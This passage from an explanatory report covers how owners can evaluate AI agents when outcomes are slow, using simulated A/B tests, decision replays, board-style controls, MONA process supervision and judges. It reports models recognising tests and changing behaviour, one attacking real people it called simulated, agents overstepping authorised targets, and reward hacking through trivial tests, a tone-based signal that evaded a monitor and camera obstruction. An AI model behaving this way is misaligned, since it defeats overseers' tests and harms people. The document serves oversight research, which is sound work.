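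By comparison, always guessing that the new banner was better would have been right 57% of the time. The real tests were so noisy that two runs of the same test would have agreed on which banner was better only 69% of the time, so this set of tests could hardly have shown that a simulator was very good. On the choice between launching, rejecting and waiting for more evidence, the simulation matched the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Hut and Masoero conclude that their results are not clear evidence that the simulator can predict which version is better.

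The simulated customers also reacted far too strongly. The researchers corrected for this by comparing simulated with real behaviour before each test began. On 16 of the comparisons, the correction cut the squared error about 77-fold, after they subtracted the noise in the real results. But most real effects were small, so shrinking every prediction towards zero would reduce the error a lot even if the predictions couldn't help identify the better banner.

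Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports similar results from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of this kind and so had an interest in finding better ones. A Google model used screenshots to predict the winners of 330 real tests of web pages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.14. On the tests with a statistically significant winner, it scored 0.11, which could be luck. A larger model did no better, and 15 human experts scored about 0.

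Repeating a decision gives the model no new information, so its answers can be consistent and still wrong. In one set of the study's tests, the model's repeated votes were unanimous 33 times. An earlier run had covered 31 of these tests, and the two runs agreed on all 31. Yet only 76% of the unanimous picks were right, while always picking the new page would have been right 94% of the time.

Results from real tests can make a simulation more accurate. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used 417 old headline tests from the website Upworthy in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Questions lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. A small OpenAI model predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The researchers then used human results to learn how the model's predictions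 related to real clicks, and corrected the predictions accordingly. The best corrected estimates were drops of 0.072 and 0.079 points, close enough to the real effect that chance could explain the difference.

But the correction needs human results, which don't exist for a new kind of change. Persson and colleagues point out that a correction can pass every check on past changes and still fail on the next one. An experiment on people gives the right answer on average because it assigns them at random, whereas one on language models is "correct only by assumption". Those assumptions are hardest to defend for unfamiliar changes, where a simulation would save the most.

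Predicting long-term outcomes from a simulation requires two sets of assumptions. The simulated click has to stand in for the real click, and the real click has to stand in for what happens a year later. Each step needs its own version of the surrogacy condition, under which the early measure captures the whole effect on the later outcome. Suppose each step gets the direction of an effect right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The final prediction is then right when both steps are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. For a supply contract, the owner would have to simulate the supplier's behavior in the first six months and then trust it to predict the next four and a half years.

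### When the model recognises a test

A replay is useful only if the agent behaves in it as it would in real use. Suppose an agent makes a harmful choice 10% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of replays as tests, it will make the harmful choice in only 1% of replays. So if a new version makes the harmful choice in 1% of replays and the old one did in 10%, the new version may be safer, or it may only be better at recognising tests.

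AISI could not tell which of these explained the improvement in Anthropic's models. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5's reasoning mention that the exercise might be an alignment test, and the newer models raised the possibility much more often. Recognition can also raise the measured rate, because a model that believes the people around it are simulated may do things to them that it would not do to real people. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools' replies were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. The equivalent figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the earlier GPT-5.5, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning may become more common in later models.

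One reply is that harmful behaviour in a suspected simulation is still bad news, because models can also mistake the real world for a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. OpenAI has found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use of a model. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. Good behaviour is still weak evidence when the model recognises the test.

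The other reply is to build tests out of real work, which makes them harder to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether records came from tests or real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of standard tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. An owner who replays the agent's own past cases would get much of this benefit without extra work. The benefit shrinks if the owner changes the record to ask what would have happened otherwise, because each change could introduce something that looks wrong.

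### What a rebuilt situation leaves out

A replay can also mislead if the record lacks whatever made the original situation unusual. Before every replay, AISI's researchers substituted neutral terms for words like "persona", which the original summary had used for real people. This made the test fairer to the maintainer's side, but it also removed wording that may have contributed to the attack.

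Rebuilding a situation from its general description is riskier still. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on an earlier incident in which the company's agents attacked outside systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's 100 scenarios the order was reversed, with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Both tested whether a model stuck on a hard task would attack something outside that task. An owner who had seen only one of the tests might have been confidently wrong about which model was safer.

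Owners can reduce this problem by saving the whole situation when a consequential decision is made, instead of reconstructing it later. This is easiest when the agent's surroundings are software. Williams and colleagues tried it with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. An unreleased model could do damage on live systems, so they gave it simulated tools. The simulator ran commands that needed nothing from outside on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and returned the real results. For the rest, another model made up a plausible reply using the original record, a database of past replies and read-only access to some network services.

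They then showed a language model, acting as judge, pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. When the records were simulated without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. With all of the help, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might have found differences that this one missed.

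Code is also the case where a simulation can come close to showing an action's results. If an agent's change breaks an exact copy of a program, it will break the original too, and the owner finds out in minutes. But even an exact copy can't show whether customers will like the program. An owner can copy almost nothing about a negotiation exactly, because the other side is a person or a company whose reasons never appear in the record.

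### Checking a simulator against the future

Every customer simulator described here was tested on experiments that had already finished. Nobody has shown that one can predict the result of a five-year contract signed today, which would take five years to check. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were properly tested because the researchers fixed them before seeing the results, but those results were available soon after the release.

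Testing a simulator on old business decisions can also mislead, because the model's training data may include the outcomes. Persson and colleagues checked for memorisation in their headline study. They gave their model the first four words of 300 Upworthy headlines, asked it to complete them, and found little sign that it had memorised any. The risk is greater with well-known acquisitions, because the training data probably covers how they turned out. A simulator that "predicts" the failure of a famous merger may only be reproducing what it was trained on. An owner could rule this out by using deals made after the training data ends, but each result would take three years, and the model would be obsolete before the check was complete.

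A large company could avoid this problem by testing the simulator on its private records. Thousands of ordinary supply contracts never reach the news, so their results are unlikely to be in any model's training data, and the company already knows what those results were. It could hide them, have the simulator predict them, and count how many predictions were right. But this would only test the simulator on contracts that people negotiated in past conditions. If an agent started writing new kinds of contracts, the company would have no past results to check the simulator's predictions against.

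## Judging a decision before its outcome is known

Shareholders can't A/B test a chief executive. They can't give half of the company to one candidate and half to another, and a chief executive's large decisions are few and take years to show results. Shareholders still have some control over the people who run their companies. An owner who can't experiment on an AI agent could use the same methods of control, or could have someone judge each decision before the agent carries it out.

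### How shareholders control a chief executive

A chief executive works under a mandate and other checks, none of which requires a control group. The executive may sign ordinary contracts alone but needs the board's approval for a large purchase, and some mergers also need a shareholder vote. Outside auditors check the accounts. The board sets the executive's pay and can dismiss the executive, and a court can hold the executive liable for fraud.

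In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström worked out which measurements should affect a manager's pay. In his model, the owner can't see what the manager does, and profit depends partly on luck. An extra measurement is worth using whenever it carries information about the manager's actions that profit doesn't. If a is the action, x is profit and y is the extra measurement, then y is useless only if

P(y | x, a) = P(y | x)

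Once the owner knows the profit, the manager's action makes no difference to what y is likely to be. This condition has the same form as the surrogacy condition for early measures.

A rival's profit can be useful by this standard, even though the manager has no influence over it. Suppose market conditions shift every profit margin in an industry with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points a year, and each company's own luck shifts its margin with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance of one company's margin is then 3² + 1² = 10. If the board subtracts the margin of a typical rival, the market's effect cancels out and the variance falls to 1² + 1² = 2. By the calculation used for fund managers, detecting a chief executive who adds 1 point a year takes 2.8² × 10, or about 78 years, without the rival's figures and about 16 years with them.

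Holmström's principle also supports looking at how a manager reached a decision. If a supplier goes bankrupt, notes showing that the manager studied its accounts before signing provide evidence about his or her conduct that the bankruptcy doesn't.

### Skill and luck at the top

Few chief executives serve for 16 years, so boards must judge most of them on shorter records. Management researchers have argued for decades about how informative these records are. They estimate a "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company performance that is associated with who is in charge, after allowing for the year, the industry and the company.

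In 2014 Markus Fitza tested how much of this effect was chance. On real data, the usual method attributed 17.7% of the variation in return on assets to chief executives. Fitza then replaced every return with a random number, so that skill could not matter, and repeated the analysis. The method still attributed 13.3% of the variation to chief executives. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance.

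The false effect appears because most executives don't serve long enough for their luck to average out. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test on 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. In random data, each extra average the method fits explains about 1/20,348 of the variation by luck. Fitting an average for each executive, instead of one for each company, adds 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 averages. These should produce a false effect of about 11%, and Quigley and Graffin found one of 11.0%.

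But they argue that Fitza's conclusion doesn't follow. A standard correction for the number of averages reduces the effect to zero in the random data and 13.0% in the real data. A multilevel model with partial pooling gives 0.1% in the random data and 21.8% in the real data. Fitza's reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), argues that better methods don't remove the problem and that the effect is still mostly luck under more realistic assumptions about chance. For example, a commodity boom that lasts for an executive's whole term is easy to mistake for skill. By contrast, Hambrick and Quigley attributed about 38% of the variation to chief executives, in a passage quoted in Eagle Talon Partners' *The CEO Effect on Firm Performance*. Quigley et al. (2021) see growing evidence that the effect is large, though Quigley has been a party to the dispute throughout.

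The disagreement affects how much weight a board should give to one executive's record. With partial pooling, a record of n years should get a weight of n/(n + R), where R is the unexplained variance divided by the variance between executives. On Quigley and Graffin's multilevel estimates, R is 50.9/21.8 = 2.3, so a five-year record should get a weight of 68%. On Fitza's 2014 figures, R is about 12 and the weight is 29%. Both weights are probably too high, because they assume that each year's luck is independent of the last. Boards also don't assign executives to companies at random, so a good record may partly reflect the state of the company when the executive arrived.

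Shareholders therefore can't have relied on results alone, and much of whatever control they have must come from the other tools.

### Which of these tools fit an agent

Mandates, approvals and audits carry over well from human managers to AI agents. A company can only forbid a manager to sign contracts above $10,000, but it can build an agent's software to block them. It can also keep a complete log of what the agent read, wrote and did, and replay the decision with fresh copies of the agent. The auditor is the weak point. Arthur Andersen earned fees from Enron and approved its accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. An AI auditor has no such fees to protect, but if it is built on the same model as the agent, it may miss the same errors.

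Pay, dismissal and liability influence managers partly because managers want money and a good next job, and don't want to go to court. An AI agent has no salary to lose and no assets for a court to seize. Replacing a bad agent removes it, as dismissal removes a bad manager, but the owner can't count on the prospect of replacement to make the agent more careful. An agent that did care about being replaced could even be dangerous, since it would have a reason to hide its mistakes.

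For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to pay is the reward a developer uses in training, which changes how later versions behave. Holmström's principle is still useful because neither an agent nor an owner learns much from a reward based on luck.

The vendor does have money, a reputation and legal standing. A customer could demand a contract that requires the vendor to pay for certain losses, which would give the vendor a strong reason to test its agents carefully. But the vendor would still need a way to tell a good version from a bad one. And if one faulty version served thousands of customers, their combined losses might exceed what the vendor could pay.

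### Rewarding steps that a judge approves

Most agent training rewards results, such as whether the finished program works. Process supervision instead has a judge score each step on its merits. The judge can do this before anyone knows the outcome, so luck and delay don't affect the score.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a strict form of this for reinforcement learning. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the agent's action at step i to increase

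rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a judge's opinion:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here A is approval, the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the judge expects to help. If an early step makes a later reward easier to get in a way the judge doesn't notice, training doesn't credit the step for that reward.

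One of the MONA experiments shows how the method differs from ordinary training. A small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 1 for correctness, and the program then scores 0.7 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total scores, 1.7 and 2 (with γ = 1), so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step on the correctness score alone, which is 1 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests trivial.

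These scores are invented, but the models did behave this way. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and it earned high rewards for programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. The judge's scores were the same in both cases.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through its tone, which the monitor almost never detected. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, but called the same figures a cause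 for concern when the applicant was English. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

The third test was a simple grid world in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't.

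These are small tests. The two with language models had only two steps each, and in the programming test the researchers told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. But the tests do show that a judge can prevent some kinds of cheating that it can't recognise.

That protection works only if the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because this influenced the copy. If an owner tries to improve a judge by showing it simulated results, training on the judge's scores could similarly teach the agent to exploit the simulation.

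MONA also can't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. The programming agent could have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The agent still has a reason to win over the judge, for instance with a persuasive but misleading explanation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the judge can assess accurately. For a purchasing agent, that might be one email or one clause, but the decision to buy a company is a very large step.

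### Good plans that look bad

With this method, an agent can't learn a good plan if the judge doesn't see why it is good. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. A judge would probably have scored the move badly, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have been very unlikely to produce it. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they expected developers to notice and correct.

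An owner who relies on a judge gives up the most where results are plentiful. AlphaGo could find surprising moves because it could play an enormous number of games and see who won each one. An agent that buys five companies a year can't discover a brilliant acquisition strategy this way, because the results are too few and too slow to train on, so its owner gives up less by relying on a judge. The judge may still reject a good but unusual plan that the agent reached by reasoning. But when an expert can't follow a plan and no results exist, the owner has little basis for telling whether it is brilliant or bad.

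### How good the judges are

A judge doesn't need to be right every time to be useful for comparing two agents. Suppose both agents propose a plan for each of a series of cases, and version B's plan is really the better one in 60% of them. If the judge picks the better plan with probability q, it will prefer B's plan in a share

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

of cases. A perfect judge would prefer B in 60%, and the owner would need about 196 cases to distinguish that from an even split. A judge who is right 77% of the time would prefer B in 55.4%, which takes about 670 cases. One who is right 60% of the time would prefer B in only 52%, which takes 4,900. In general, errors multiply the number of cases by 1/(2q − 1)². This may still be affordable, since the agents can work on old or invented cases and nobody has to wait for results. But more cases help only if the errors are random. If the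 judge likes confident prose and B writes more confidently, every additional case makes the owner surer of the wrong answer.

The figures of 77% and 60% come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested AI models on a hard judgement, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. An Anthropic model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field rated them, with four scoring each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

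The experts agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict. A researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues outside the pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher still held a preference with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

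The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, this is barely distinguishable from chance, and if all 19 models guessed independently, there would be a 40% to 50% chance that at least one would do this well. Some evidence suggests Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% when it reasoned briefly to 60% when it reasoned at length, and a different scoring method showed a similar rise. It also scored 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, although they, like the experts, were instructed not to. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places.

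Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though Baig and colleagues describe both as among the best on general tests of AI agents. An owner therefore can't assume that a more capable agent is a better judge.

One reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the study gave neither people nor models enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. A board considering a $100 million purchase would spend far longer and might do better.

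A more basic limit is that the study measures only whether a judge agrees with experts. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out whether the experts were right. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels are also human opinions, in this case peer reviewers' scores for the soundness of the papers. *TastyBench* instead compared models' rankings of papers with how quickly the papers later gained citations. Leading models predicted this badly, though *TastyBench* also expresses doubt that citations are a good measure of research quality.

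### When to trust an expert's intuition

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a joint paper on when to trust expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often excellent. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert can see predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, which is a reason not to read too much into the strongly confident labels in TASTE.

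Reliable expert intuition requires nearly the same conditions as a useful A/B test: many similar cases, fast outcomes and clear causes. When an owner turns to experts because experiments don't work, the experts have therefore often had little to learn from either. A director who has approved a dozen acquisitions knows how perhaps eight of them turned out, and factors other than the decision affected all eight.

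Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but who was infecting them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands. With a judge of AI agents, the problem is missing feedback. Nobody finds out how a rejected plan would have done, so the judge can keep rejecting good plans without any evidence of a mistake.

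The two conditions apply to intuition, but a judge can also check the agent's reasoning. Before anyone knows how an acquisition turns out, an accountant can notice that the agent counted the same revenue twice. Some specialists also see many more cases than any one owner does. A lawyer at a large firm, for example, may work on hundreds of mergers. Judges are probably most reliable on parts of a decision such as the accounting and legal work, and least reliable on whether two companies will be worth more together.

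### Giving the judge feedback

An owner can create some of the missing feedback by requiring forecasts. Before a purchase, the agent and the judge each write down probabilities for a dozen events whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as the target keeping its three largest customers. The owner should choose the events, since the agent could choose ones that are easy to predict.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's true probability is q, the average score is

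(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q, so an honest forecast gives the best expected score.

Suppose a skilled forecaster says either 80% or 20% each time, and events happen at those rates. The forecaster's average score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Single scores have a standard deviation of 0.24, so it takes 2.8² × 0.24²/0.09², or about 56 independent forecasts, to show that the forecaster does better than always saying 50%. Twelve forecasts about one acquisition are not independent, because a recession would upset many of them together. If the correlation between their scores is 0.2, the owner needs 3.2 times as many forecasts, or about 180. That means fifteen acquisitions, which take three years at five a year, plus up to a year for the last outcomes to be known.

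Three or four years is a long time, but collecting 400 decisions for each of two versions would take 80. Forecasts also protect the owner from hindsight bias, since nobody can later claim to have predicted the loss of a customer when they didn't. Like other early measures, forecasts can mislead, because someone who predicts the first year well may still be wrong about the fifth. They can also be checked only for plans that the owner carries out.

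Another remedy is to divide the argument for a decision into claims that different people or programs can check. The case for buying a company might depend on 20 claims, such as that its debts total $12 million and that it owns its main patent. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. If checking raises each to 99%, that chance rises to 82%. Many claims of these kinds recur from one acquisition to the next, so the checkers get practice and feedback. Someone still has to judge whether the list omits anything important and whether the purchase is wise if everything on it is true.

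Owners can sometimes split one large decision into smaller ones. A company that needs a part for five years could buy it from two suppliers on six-month contracts. It would then get 20 results instead of one, and the first would arrive after six months, in time for the agent and the judge to learn from it. The results would be less informative than 20 separate cases because they concern only two suppliers. If short contracts add 2% to a $1 million total, the company pays $20,000 for this information and the freedom to leave a supplier.

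Some decisions, such as whether to settle a lawsuit or go to trial, can't be split into smaller ones. For these, the owner can have the agent prepare the arguments and evidence and leave the final decision to a person. Boards already have this arrangement with chief executives. It works only as well as the person can judge what the agent prepared.
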